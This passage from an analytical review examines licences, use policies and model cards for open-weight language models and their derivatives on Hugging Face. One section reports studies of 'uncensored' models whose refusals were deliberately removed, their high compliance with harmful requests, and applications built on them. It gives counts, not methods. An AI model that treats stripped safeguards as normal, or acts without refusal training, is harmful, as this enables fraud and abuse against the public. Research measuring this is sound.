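If the student behind *mailhand* had fine-tuned a Qwen model instead of a Llama model, the student would have seen an Apache licence on the model page and no mention of a use policy. If *mailhand* then did something Alibaba's use policy forbids, Alibaba would struggle to show that the student had agreed to that policy.

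Meta avoids this particular problem by making its policy part of the Llama licence, and anyone who downloads a Llama model from the official repository must click to accept the terms. But Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that even terms like these give a developer much control. Their argument, which concerns American law, has several steps:

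- The usual way to enforce a licence is to withdraw permission and sue for copyright infringement. Copyright probably doesn't protect model weights, because an automated process produces them and they are functional. In that case the developer has no permission to withdraw.
- The developer can still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. People regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. Someone who downloads such a copy has agreed to nothing.
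- Even a person who clicked to accept may have a defence. Federal copyright law can override contract claims that would create a private version of copyright, and courts disagree about how far this goes.

The last step affects some terms more than others. Bans on building competing models are the most vulnerable, followed by rules on naming derivatives, such as Meta's, which closely resemble control over copying. Bans on impersonating people or writing malicious code matter most for safety, and they may be the most likely to survive because a court could see them as protecting privacy and public safety.

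All of this is a forecast, because when Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms, even though people had used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that did this, but under a California statute. In 2023, Meta sent takedown requests to people who hosted unofficial copies of its Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and recipients began to contest the requests.

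Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache licence for models and attaching the use policy as an exhibit. This would remove the conflict between the licence and the policy, and put the policy where downloaders can see it. It would help much less when someone re-uploads a model without its licence, which is the harder problem for anyone who wants the terms to stay attached to the model.

### The case for licences without use limits

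The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source licences, does not allow a licence to discriminate against fields of endeavour, so one that bans medical or military use doesn't qualify. This rule lets a developer combine work from a dozen projects without comparing their lists of forbidden uses. That comparison would be laborious, since 127 different restrictions are in circulation.

Klyman notes that developers alone decide which uses are acceptable and rarely disclose how they enforce their policies. Some also use these policies to keep out competitors. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's outputs to improve most other language models, though Meta later dropped this restriction. Strict enforcement can also hinder researchers. Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute applies to everyone, including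 people who never saw the licence, and fraud remains illegal even under a permissive licence.

Chae and colleagues reply that a use policy can do some good even if no court enforces it. It tells developers what others expect of them, and a site such as Hugging Face can remove or hide a model that people repeatedly misuse. They also argue that clear limits help researchers by showing them what is allowed, and that weak voluntary rules may lead governments to impose stricter ones. Henderson and Lemley accept part of this. They think some use restrictions are good for the world and that losing them has a downside.

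The point about hosting sites is the strongest part of the reply, because a site can enforce its own rules without proving that anyone breached a contract with Meta or Alibaba. But a site could also do that under a single policy of its own that applied to every model, whatever its licence. The point about expectations depends on people seeing the policy, and a policy that the model page never mentions can hardly influence the people who download the model. Chae and colleagues leave open whether use policies reduce misuse at all. They suggest comparing misuse rates for models with more and less complete governance documents, but warn that it would be difficult to establish cause.

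## What happens to documentation and safety training in derivative models

A derivative model starts from its parent's weights, but the parent's model card, licence text and use policy carry over only if the uploader copies them. Safety training carries over with the weights because it is part of them. Laboratories usually train a chat model to refuse harmful requests before they release it, so a fine-tuned copy starts out with those refusals. Further training can weaken them by accident, and some people remove them on purpose.

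### Rebuilding the family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces such changes across Hugging Face, using the records of 1.86 million models to rebuild their family trees. The study relies on a tag in which uploaders name the base model and how they altered it. If the student behind *mailhand* tags the email model this way, it becomes a child of Meta's Llama model, and someone else's compressed copy of it becomes a grandchild. The tree for IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 models. The original has 18 children, but only two of those have children of their own. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations.

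The family trees leave out every derivative whose uploader didn't tag its parent model. Hugging Face stores this tag in the header of the model card, so a model without a card normally has no recorded parent. Laufer and colleagues found that nearly every model in a family tree has a card, against 67 per cent of all models on the site. But a model generally needs a card to appear in a tree, so this difference doesn't show that people who build on existing models document their own models more often.

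To measure how closely two models resemble each other, Laufer and colleagues counted the terms in each model's metadata (its tags, task, licence, languages and so on) and gave rare terms more weight. They then computed the cosine similarity of the two lists, which is 1 if the models have the same mix of terms and 0 if they have none in common. For a single trait, they used a mutation rate that compares the values a parent and its child list:

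$$\text{mutation rate} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of values that both list}}{\text{number of values that at least one lists}}$$

If the parent lists English, French and German and the child lists French, German and Italian, they share two of the four languages, so the rate is 0.5. A model has only one licence, so for licences the rate is either 0 or 1, and its average is the share of children whose licence differs from the parent's.

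Two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Random changes would have the opposite effect, since each model would differ from the parent in its own way. Developers therefore tend to make the same changes. Shared software probably explains part of this, because a popular training tool adds the same tags to every model trained with it.

### Looser licences and shorter cards

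About 48,000 of the 320,065 parent-child pairs (15 per cent) had different licences. For any two licences, Laufer and colleagues counted how often children switched in each direction and drew an arrow in the more common one. They then searched for the ranking of the 20 most common licences that agreed with the most arrows. The best ranking fits 132 of 140 arrows (94 per cent) and 84 per cent of the individual changes. A ranking chosen for its fit would match more than half of the arrows even if the changes were random, but far fewer than 94 per cent.

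Google's Gemma terms come first in the ranking, followed by the licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.2. When a derivative drops the Gemma terms, its new label is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, and neither of those includes Gemma's use restrictions. The far end of the ranking also has copyleft licences such as GPL 3.0, which require people who distribute an altered version to keep the same terms. (Laufer and colleagues count CC BY 4.0 as copyleft too, although it mainly asks for credit. The loss of restrictions is therefore clearer than the move towards copyleft.)

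The student can't cancel Meta's terms by labelling the model "apache-2.0", but a firm that checks only the label would think it could use the model for almost anything. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers feel more pressure to be open than fear of legal enforcement. But people who carelessly picked a familiar licence without checking the parent's would produce much the same pattern. The 15 per cent figure also covers children of Apache and MIT models, which had few restrictions to lose, so the share that changed licence could be well above 15 per cent among derivatives of Gemma and Llama.

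On average, a derivative model's card is about half as long as its parent's, a drop of roughly 5,000 characters. The average derivative's card still has about 5,000 characters, more than the site-wide average of 3,576. The comparison counts a parent once for each of its derivatives, so a laboratory's long card for a popular model can count hundreds of times.

About 30 per cent of derivatives have model cards containing the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". These words appear in the cards of fine-tuned models and adapters (small sets of extra weights attached to a model), but not in those of merged or compressed models, which suggests that training software wrote them. Such software can fill in the training settings but has no information about what the model is unsuitable for.

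### Safety text in the derivatives of small models

Card length is a poor guide to safety content, because a short card could still contain the one warning a reader needs. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, counted safety content more directly while looking for fine-tuned models to test. In January 2026 they collected 1,253 derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B, a small Meta model. They kept the 521 whose cards contained keywords about fine-tuning or safety, then had a language model answer four yes/no questions about each card. According to its answers, 422 cards documented the task, 436 the training method and 148 the dataset. Only 60 documented any safety-related intent or measure.

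Those 60 cards are 4.8 per cent of the derivatives collected and 11.5 per cent of those kept by keyword. (The judge gave answers for only 511 cards, which would make it 11.7 per cent.) The 4.8 per cent figure is the better estimate for derivatives in general, provided that the discarded cards had nothing about safety. That seems likely, since words such as "safety" or "refusal" would have kept a card in. The same procedure gave these results for other base models:

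| Base model | Derivatives collected | Kept by keyword | Safety documented | Share of collected | Share of kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,253 | 521 | 60 | 4.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 562 | 388 | 41 | 7.3% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 324 | 230 | 36 | 11.1% | 15.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 549 | 159 | 10 | 1.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3,353 | 2,322 | 324 | 9.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 132 | 114 | 12 | 9.1% | 10.5% |

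The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and its answers may contain many errors. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, compared several language models with human labels on the related task of deciding whether a chatbot had complied with a harmful request. The much larger Llama 3.3 70B matched 68 per cent of the human labels, while GPT-5 matched 99.7 per cent.

The question about safety was also broad. "Safety-related intent" can include an announcement that the model no longer refuses anything. Han and Takahashi put "Yes" under safety note for one such model, which its maker had altered to stop it refusing, in a table of the models they later tested. Some of the 60 cards may therefore document the removal of a safeguard. Even taken at face value, the shares are far below the 75 per cent that Chae and colleagues found when they searched the cards of the 500 most-downloaded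 models for very broad safety keywords.

Han and Takahashi then tested whether fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals. Their safety score is the average percentage of harmful requests, across five sets of test prompts, that a model did not comply with. Seven derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B scored on average 3.1 points lower than Meta's chat version. (Han and Takahashi report 4.9 points, but they include Meta's own release from before the safety training.) The results varied a lot:

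- One Llama derivative gained 6 points, while another lost 14 despite training on a dataset about content safety.
- Among four Qwen derivatives, a coding model lost 13 points and a model for using software tools gained 18.
- The Llama derivative whose maker had tried to remove its refusals lost only 2 points.

The last result is odd, so it is a reason not to rely on any single score. Han and Takahashi also chose the models by hand, so the averages don't describe derivatives in general. But the results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals, and a developer couldn't predict this from the cards. Some models improved and others got much worse, whether or not they had a safety note.

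### Models published with refusals removed

Some developers deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise the result as "uncensored". Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for such words and found 8,608 model repositories as of September 2025. The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so the count probably includes models that nobody altered to stop refusing. He tested 20 of the models on 50 unsafe prompts. On average they complied with 80 per cent, against 19 per cent for five unmodified models.

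Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They gathered 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored", and did not check all of the more than 700,000 language models they say Hugging Face hosted. They labelled some candidates by reading their descriptions, then used a program to classify the rest by the models and datasets used to build them. When tested, 84 of the identified models answered 69 per cent of harmful requests without refusing, compared with 23 per cent for 22 models with safeguards.

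This count covers any model without safeguards, including models that never had them. Five of the ten most-downloaded entries are base models such as GPT-J and Mistral 7B, which their developers released without training them to refuse. These five account for about 28 per cent of all downloads in the list. Neither count therefore measures only the deliberate removal of safeguards.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) separates the people who alter models from those who repackage them. Between January 2024 and March 2026 it found 3,471 original models with refusals removed and 8,164 compressed copies, or 2.4 copies per original. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals; 61 per cent of them published only one such model, while 22 accounts produced 31 per cent of the originals. At least 1,011 accounts published compressed copies, but three of them published 52 per cent of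 the copies.

These copies matter because they run on ordinary computers and remain available if the original disappears. One of the three accounts has since vanished from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models persist elsewhere. Some of the copying is not ideological, since another of the three accounts converts models of every kind and only 6 per cent of its output is uncensored models.

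10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37 per cent, while cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16 per cent each. It classed 25 per cent as explicitly malicious, meaning that their developers designed them for purposes such as hacking or fraud, and the rest as ambiguous. Most of these projects are obscure, averaging about seven stars.

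10a Labs argues that the missing safeguards are a deliberate choice even in the ambiguous cases, but its own data suggest that some developers may have chosen a model because it was easy to install. A single model family powers 30 per cent of the applications. 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's presence in the registry of Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, from which developers can install it with one command. The classifications are also uncertain because they come from one pass by a language model, and 10a Labs did not measure its precision or recall.

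### Neglect or deliberate removal

One explanation for the missing safeguards is neglect. Developers fine-tune a model for some ordinary purpose, accept whatever model card the software generates and never test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. The other is that a small group removes safeguards on purpose and supplies the resulting models to everyone else who wants them. The group's 8,608 repositories are about 0.4 per cent of the 2 million models that Hugging Face hosted at the time. The share among chat models must be higher, because many of those 2 million are image classifiers and other models that never refused anything.

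Downloads give a better idea of use. The models in Sokhansanj's collection had 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single unmodified model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Five accounts served 61 per cent of these downloads, and 20 accounts served 86 per cent, so the distribution of uncensored models is even more concentrated than their production.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads across the whole site from June 2020 to August 2025, counting at most one per user per day for each model. Sokhansanj's collection accounts for at most about 2 per cent of that total, and probably less, because Sokhansanj's figure includes repeated downloads by the same user. Ordinary derivatives are much more popular. In the sample of leading models that the paper examined in detail, models made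 by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, received 21 per cent of downloads.

That sample has 2,875 models, drawn from the 200 most downloaded each week, and covers about half of all downloads. Annotators checked whether each model's developer had disclosed the training data. For derivatives, they looked only at the data used in the latest round of training. The share of downloads going to models with disclosed and available data fell from 79 per cent in the years up to 2022 to 40 per cent in 2025. The share going to models with no documented licence rose from 17 to 31 per cent.

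The share of downloads under licences with an acceptable use policy fell from 14.5 per cent in 2023 to 9.7 per cent in 2025. A caption in the paper describes these licences as replacing open-use ones, but the main table shows open-use licences steady at about 55 per cent. The figures show that missing licences and undisclosed data are common among the most downloaded models, but not how many downstream developers dropped a policy, because they cover original models as well as derivatives.

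Neglect is the better explanation for the missing documentation, because the problem is far too widespread to be the work of a thousand or so accounts, and generated model cards are an obvious cause. Deliberate removal of safety training explains the most extreme changes in behaviour, such as the jump from 19 to 80 per cent compliance. The models altered this way make up a low share of downloads, but that is only partly reassuring, because someone planning a fraud needs to download a model only once.

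The largest unknown is still how much safety training models lose through ordinary fine-tuning. A loss of 3 points matters little in one model, but it could add up across the many derivatives in use. Measuring the loss would require testing a random sample of derivatives against their parents, since neither tags nor cards record whether a model still refuses harmful requests.

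## Licence terms traced from datasets to applications

Licence terms can go missing at steps other than fine-tuning, because training datasets and the applications that load the finished model also have licences. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) traced licences from datasets to models to applications. They collected the records of all 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face as of 22 April 2025 and linked the popular models to 136,375 GitHub repositories. They report that 35.5 per cent of the links from a model to an application violate the model's licence.

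Two earlier studies each covered one step. *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation, Supply Chain* (Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of datasets and models. *PeaTMOSS* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2024) linked models to applications and found incompatible licences in only 0.24 per cent of the links. The newer figure is about 150 times higher, for much the same kind of software. The team behind it and the PeaTMOSS team found their applications in similar ways, so most of the gap probably comes from how they decided that two licences conflict.

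### Linking an application to a model

GitHub does not list the models a project uses, so researchers have to work them out from the code. Jewitt and colleagues took the 9,112 models with more than 20 likes and searched GitHub's Python files for each model's full name, such as `microsoft/codebert-base`. They found 1,164,743 files. Because a name may appear only in a comment, they then parsed each file and looked for calls that load or run a model, using about 11,000 patterns. They found such calls for 6,999 of the models.

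Suppose *mailhand*, the hypothetical email agent, loads the student's fine-tuned model with the call `from_pretrained("student/Llama-mailhand")`. If that model has more than 20 likes, the search finds the file, the parser finds the call, and the repository gets a link to the model. If the student commented out that line, the parser would drop it. If the student kept the model's name in a separate settings file so that users could swap models, the search would miss *mailhand*.

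The links the method finds are mostly right. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a similar method in *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* and checked 50 links by hand. All 50 were correct, so an error rate above about 6 per cent is unlikely. But the method misses many links. Jiang and colleagues identified 28,575 repositories that load models from a hub and could name a specific model for only 15,129 (53 per cent) of them.

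The 2025 audit gives the same number, 136,375, for the repositories that its name search found and for those left after parsing. A follow-up, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), started with 194,674 repositories and confirmed 167,959 (86 per cent) by parsing, so the earlier count may include some projects that only mention a model. Only 66,819 of the follow-up's confirmed repositories had at least one star. The 2025 audit doesn't mention filtering by stars, and many of its "applications" are probably coursework and experiments.

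### Grouping the licences

Hundreds of different licence names appear in the data. Jewitt and colleagues sorted them into groups with similar conditions, shown here with the three non-commercial groups merged:

| Group | Typical licences and conditions | Share of dataset licences | Share of model licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache 2.0, CC BY: keep the notices | 70.8% | 62.8% |
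| Machine-learning | Llama, OpenRAIL: often restrict uses and require passing the restrictions on | 9.2% | 19.0% |
| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC and its variants: no commercial use | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA, LGPL: altered versions keep the same or compatible terms | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| Copyleft | GPL: a stronger form of the same condition | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Public domain | CC0: no conditions | 2.0% | 0.4% |
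| No derivatives | CC BY-ND: no altered versions | 0.3% | under 0.1% |
| Unknown | | 7.5% | 13.5% |

These shares cover only items with a licence tag, which were about 37 per cent of the models and 25 per cent of the datasets. Licence tagging has not improved since. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026) scanned about 2.9 million models and found no licence on almost 70 per cent.

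A licence tag on Hugging Face doesn't always identify the terms, because one of the options is "other". Stalnaker and colleagues read the pages of the 25 most-downloaded models with that tag and could not find a licence for two of them, even after searching the web. In a random sample of 25 more, ten had empty model cards. Dataset tags have the same problem. Of the 43,455 pairings of a model with a training dataset that they examined, 27 per cent involved a dataset with a custom or "other" licence.

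For the applications, Jewitt and colleagues ran ScanCode, a program that recognises licence texts, on each repository's licence and notice files. ScanCode can find several licences in one repository, which probably explains why the audit lists 513,561 licences for 136,375 repositories.

### Deciding that two licences conflict

The audit then looks up each pair of licences in a compatibility matrix, a table with a row for every upstream licence, a column for every downstream one, and a verdict in each cell. The verdict can depend on which licence is upstream. A GPL-licensed application can include MIT-licensed code, but an MIT-licensed application can't include GPL code and drop the GPL's conditions.

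Jewitt and colleagues began with a compatibility matrix for ordinary software licences from the Open Source Automation Development Lab, an industry association. They added the official compatibility rules for Creative Commons licences, then analysed machine-learning licences by hand and added verdicts for those. In principle, two licences conflict when one requires something that the other forbids. For example, if a model's licence requires sharing the source code and the application's licence prohibits it, nobody can comply with both.

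To see how much the choice of matrix affects the results, they also ran the same links through the *PeaTMOSS* matrix, which comes from a Linux Foundation table, and the matrix in the European Commission's Licensing Assistant.

| Link | Links in conflict, out of links assessed | Jewitt and colleagues' matrix | EU matrix | *PeaTMOSS* matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 13,921 of 79,667 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 1.4% |
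| Model to application | 128,568 of 362,424 | 35.5% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Dataset to application | 50,977 of 204,307 | 25.0% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The counts in the second column apply to their own matrix. The percentages are shares of links, so a repository that loads ten Llama models can count ten times. Repositories without a recognised licence are excluded. In the *PeaTMOSS* data, 43 per cent of repositories had no licence.

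The dataset-to-model rate holds up fairly well under the EU matrix, because most of these conflicts involve older kinds of licence. Share-alike datasets behind permissive models account for 37.4 per cent of the conflicts, and non-commercial datasets behind permissive models for another 18.8 per cent. However, these conflicts matter only if training a model on a dataset requires the owner's permission. Developers need no copyright licence where training is fair use, and the audit cites an American ruling, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, that treated it as such. Courts decide this case by case, as the follow-up notes. For similar reasons, Stalnaker and colleagues described the many licence mismatches they found on Hugging Face as only potential incompatibilities.

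The rate also covers only a small part of the site, because about one model in ten has a named training dataset. The dataset-to-application rate is even harder to interpret, because an application usually contains neither the dataset nor anything the application's developer made from it.

### One verdict behind the headline

The model-to-application rate is 35.5, 3.2 or 1.1 per cent, depending on the matrix. Nearly all of the difference comes from a single pattern, in which the model has a machine-learning licence and the application has a permissive one. This pattern accounts for 109,214 of the 128,568 conflicts. If those links counted as compatible, 19,354 conflicts would remain and the rate would be 5.3 per cent. (Leaving those links out of the total as well would make it 7.6 per cent.)

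The older tables, written for ordinary software, barely cover machine-learning licences. Jewitt and colleagues regard this as a serious defect, because a tool that ignores the Llama licence could wrongly report to a developer that everything is in order. They are right that such a tool would miss real problems, but the verdicts they add to fill the gap determine their headline result.

The main one is hard to reconcile with their own rule. The MIT licence doesn't forbid a developer from supplying a copy of Meta's agreement, which the Llama licence requires. Jewitt and colleagues also observe that an application's code may have a different licence from the model, provided the developer includes the model's terms. Any violation would therefore come from leaving out those terms, not from putting a permissive licence on the code. The paper doesn't explain how the audit scored a repository that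 has both an MIT licence for its code and a copy of the Llama agreement.

The *PeaTMOSS* figure has the opposite weakness. Jiang and colleagues left 47 per cent of their licence pairs unassessed because the Linux Foundation table had no entry for them, mostly where the application had no licence. About 0.46 per cent of the assessed pairs conflicted, and every conflict involved copyleft terms that the application didn't honour.

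Under a stricter rule, the rate is higher than 35.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues traced 68,778 chains from applications to models and, in many cases, on to datasets, and found at least one conflict in 52 per cent of them. Their rule requires a downstream licence to repeat every duty in the upstream one, so an MIT-licensed application conflicts with an Apache-licensed model because the two licences differ on patents and attribution. An application with no licence also conflicts, because it doesn't repeat the duty to keep notices. More than four fifths of the conflicts they found between applications and models involve only MIT, Apache 2.0 or a missing licence. Most developers would be surprised that these count as conflicts. Under this rule, *mailhand* could not avoid a conflict by switching from a Llama model to an Apache-licensed one.

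### Which licences applications keep

Jewitt and colleagues also measured how often an application has the same kind of licence as its model. For machine-learning licences the answer is 0.4 per cent. That sounds dramatic, but hardly any application has such a licence in the first place, so the right comparison is with how common each kind is among applications generally:

| Model's licence | Applications with the same kind of licence | That kind's share of all application licences |
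|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 91.9% | 90.6% |
| Copyleft | 25.3% | 6.3% |
| Non-commercial | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| Share-alike | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Machine-learning | 0.4% | 0.2% |

If developers ignored the model's licence when choosing their own, the two columns would be about equal, and for permissive licences they nearly are. Copyleft and non-commercial terms seem to have some influence, although most applications built on such models drop them. Machine-learning licences have very little influence. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that application developers treat models like ordinary software libraries, which fits this pattern well.

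### Whether a download at run time breaches the terms

The 109,214 conflicts are violations only if a developer who publishes code under a permissive licence owes something to the owner of the model that the code loads. Take a version of *mailhand* that contains the student's code, an MIT licence and the name of a Llama model published by Meta. When somebody first runs the program, their computer downloads the weights from Hugging Face. The repository itself contains no weights. (This is the normal arrangement, as GitHub blocks ordinary uploads of files above 100 MiB.)

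This is probably not a breach under most current licences. Meta's Llama 3.2 agreement requires anyone who distributes or makes available the Llama materials, or a product or service that "contains" any of them, to supply the licence and display "Built with Llama". The student's repository contains the model's name but none of the Llama materials. The MIT licence covers only what the student wrote, and users get the weights from Meta on Meta's terms. Meta kept the word "contains" for Llama 4. The Llama 2 clause, in the copy kept by AboutCode, the project behind ScanCode, is narrower. It requires people to supply the agreement when they make the materials or a derivative available to a third party, and it doesn't mention products that use them.

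The licences for Gemma and for many image models lead to the same answer for a different reason. Google requires its use restrictions to be passed on only in agreements about the use or distribution of Gemma or its derivatives, and the OpenRAIL-M licence from BigScience, a research collaboration, has a similar clause. An MIT licence on an email program is an agreement about the program, not the model, so it does not have to include the restrictions.

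Jewitt and colleagues found that 81.5 per cent of repositories that call proprietary models over the internet also have permissive licences. Few people would say that an MIT-licensed program relicenses OpenAI's model by sending requests to it, though the paper asks how these licences fit with the services' terms.

The earlier wording of Meta's licence gives the opposite view reasonable support. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024) shows that the April 2024 agreement for Llama 3 covered any product or service that "uses" the materials. Meta changed this to "contains" for Llama 3.1 three months later. An agent that loads Llama 3 clearly uses it, so its developer should have displayed "Built with Meta Llama 3", regardless of where the weights came from. Even under the earlier wording, it is less clear that the developer had to supply the agreement, because it must be supplied "with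 any such Llama Materials" and the developer supplies none.

Newer licences can also cover more than the weights. The Llama 3.2 agreement's definition of "Llama Materials" includes the code Meta publishes for running and fine-tuning the model, so anyone who copies some of that code into a public repository is distributing Llama materials. Meta might also argue that a program that downloads the model automatically "makes it available" to the user, a phrase the agreement doesn't define.

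Google's Gemma terms count access through a website or an API as distribution, as do the definitions in AboutCode's copy of OpenRAIL-M. If the student put a Gemma version of *mailhand* online for other people to use, they would have to pass on the restrictions. The GitHub repository could look the same whether or not the student did this, so an audit of repositories can't distinguish the two cases.

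Jewitt and colleagues argue in the follow-up that the law on applications is fairly settled, because models work as software dependencies and courts have enforced the conditions of open-source licences. This is a good argument about applications that ship with a model inside, but it doesn't establish that naming a model counts as shipping it. Henderson and Lemley also doubt whether copyright protects weights at all, and if it doesn't, the argument is weaker still. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) also questions whether that licence's drafters meant to take action against unethical uses or mainly to express concern about them.

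On balance, the 35.5 per cent is better read as the share of links that need checking. The audit could reduce that share considerably by separating Llama 3 from later versions and looking for repositories that include weights or Meta's code.

Wang and colleagues reported 60 such licence conflicts to the projects concerned, choosing popular projects and problems that a change of licence or a clarification could resolve. Developers confirmed eleven, denied nine and did not respond to 40. Six of the eleven confirmed cases were MIT-licensed applications that used models under OpenRAIL or Llama 2 licences, and the developers of four fixed the problem. This shows that some developers accept the stricter view, though a developer may add a notice just because it is easier than arguing.

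The low retention rate matters even if nobody has breached anything, because it suggests that very few repositories include a copy of the model's terms. A person who reads only *mailhand*'s licence would not learn that Meta forbids certain uses, but those limits still apply to them because Meta's agreement binds anyone who uses the model. The audit scanned only licence and notice files, so it would have missed any projects that mention the terms in a README.

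### A naming rule that needs no matrix

People who upload a derivative model are clearly distributing it, and some of their duties are easy to check. For example, Meta's Llama 3 licence requires the names of derivative models to begin with "Llama 3". Stalnaker and colleagues found that only 473 of the 3,335 models tagged with that licence (14.2 per cent) had names beginning with "llama3".

That figure may be too low, because a search for "llama3" would miss a name such as "Llama-3-8B-Chat". But only 72.6 per cent of the names contained "llama" anywhere, and the licence requires it, so at least 27 per cent of these models seem to break the rule even though their uploaders had declared the correct licence. This is stronger evidence that developers ignore a licence term than the 35.5 per cent figure is, although the term protects Meta's brand and has little to do with safety.

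### How many conflicts a different licence would fix

Jewitt and colleagues built LicenseRec, a tool that searches for a better licence. It lists the licences that each upstream component's terms allow and keeps those that appear on every list. If one dataset's terms allow MIT or GPL and another's allow only GPL, the tool recommends GPL. It found at least one suitable licence for 78.0 per cent of the dataset-to-model conflicts and 86.4 per cent of the model-to-application conflicts.

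The paper also reports that 14.2 per cent of the dataset-to-model conflicts are unresolvable, meaning that no licence for the model would satisfy everything upstream. A conflict counts as fixable only if the tool can recommend a licence, so the fixable and unresolvable shares should add up to 100 per cent. They add up to 92.2 per cent, leaving 7.8 per cent, about 1,090 conflicts, unexplained. The tool may have found compatible licences for these conflicts and then discarded them, since it filters its suggestions through a list of approved licences.

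The paper's example of a conflict that relicensing can't resolve, a model trained on non-commercial data, is also doubtful. Permissively licensed models trained on such data make up 18.8 per cent of the conflicts at this step, more than the whole unresolvable share, so the tool must have found a licence for some of them. The obvious choice is a non-commercial licence. A better example would be a model trained on two datasets whose licences each require anything derived from the data to carry that same licence, such as CC BY-SA and CC BY-NC-SA.

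In applications, 84.9 per cent of the conflicts involve permissive code that loads a model with a machine-learning licence, so most of the fixes must address that pattern. Changing the licence on the code seems a poor remedy because it could put Meta's restrictions on the student's email functions, which would work just as well with another company's model. BigCode's *CodeML OpenRAIL-M 0.1*, a licence for code-writing models, lets downstream users apply their own legal agreement if it includes and is consistent with the clauses on responsible use. The student could likewise keep the MIT licence for the code, add a copy of Meta's agreement, and state in the README that the agreement applies to the model.

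## Permissive labels without licence texts

Permissive licences also have terms that people must pass on, though far fewer than Meta's agreement. In the follow-up to their study of licence conflicts, Jewitt and colleagues checked whether datasets, models and applications with permissive labels include the full licence text. It was missing from 96.5 per cent of the datasets and 95.8 per cent of the models. The researchers call this "permissive washing".

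### What the licences require

The audit covers MIT, Apache 2.0 and the three-clause BSD licence. Under the MIT text, as given in SPDX's *MIT License*, every copy or substantial portion of the software must include the opening line, which names the copyright holder, and the permission below it. The Open Source Initiative's *The 3-Clause BSD License* has much the same rule, but people who distribute only a compiled program can put the text in its documentation. Apache 2.0, from the Apache Software Foundation, has more conditions. Anyone who passes on the work must supply a copy of the licence, mark the files they changed, keep existing copyright and attribution notices, and pass on the notices in any NOTICE file.

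All of these duties fall on people who redistribute somebody else's work, because owners need no permission to publish their own. A laboratory that uploads its own model without the licence text therefore breaks no condition. The student behind *mailhand* would break one by fine-tuning that model and uploading the result without the text. Jewitt and colleagues count both uploads as non-compliant, so their rates measure how often the text is missing, not how often somebody has broken a licence.

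### How the audit tested for them

Jewitt and colleagues started with the 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face on 8 August 2025. They kept models with at least one like, along with the models these were built on. They then dropped models that had no named training dataset or were not loaded by any GitHub application. This left 124,278 supply chains running from dataset to model to application. Many chains share the same model, so they contain only 3,338 datasets, 6,664 models and 28,516 applications. In 28,724 of the chains, the dataset, model and application all had one of the three permissive licences.

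For everything in those 28,724 chains, the researchers downloaded the README and any file whose name suggested a licence or notice, then ran ScanCode on them. They looked for both things that full compliance requires, the licence text and a copyright notice that names a holder, such as "Copyright 2024 Organization Name". They counted the licence text as present if ScanCode matched at least 90 per cent of it.

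| | Number | Licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

When the researchers scanned every file in a sample of repositories, they found that searching by file name had missed all the licences in only 2.2 per cent of the models and 1.4 per cent of the datasets on Hugging Face, but in 15 per cent of the applications.

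The test for licence text is strict but reasonable. The appendix to the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* offers a short notice with a web address for the licence, and a model card with only that notice would fail. But in *Applying the Apache license, version 2.0*, the foundation also tells people to copy the full text into a file called LICENSE in the top folder.

The test for a copyright notice is more debatable. American law has not required a notice since 1989, and the Apache text has only a placeholder for the owner's name, so people can copy the whole licence without naming anybody. BERT's model page and the OpenAssistant dataset both include the licence text but name no copyright holder. However, Apache 2.0 seems to call for a notice, because it defines the licensed work as one made available under the licence "as indicated by a copyright notice" (quoted in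 O'Reilly's *The Apache License, v1.1 and v2.0*).

### Labels that come from files and labels that come from metadata

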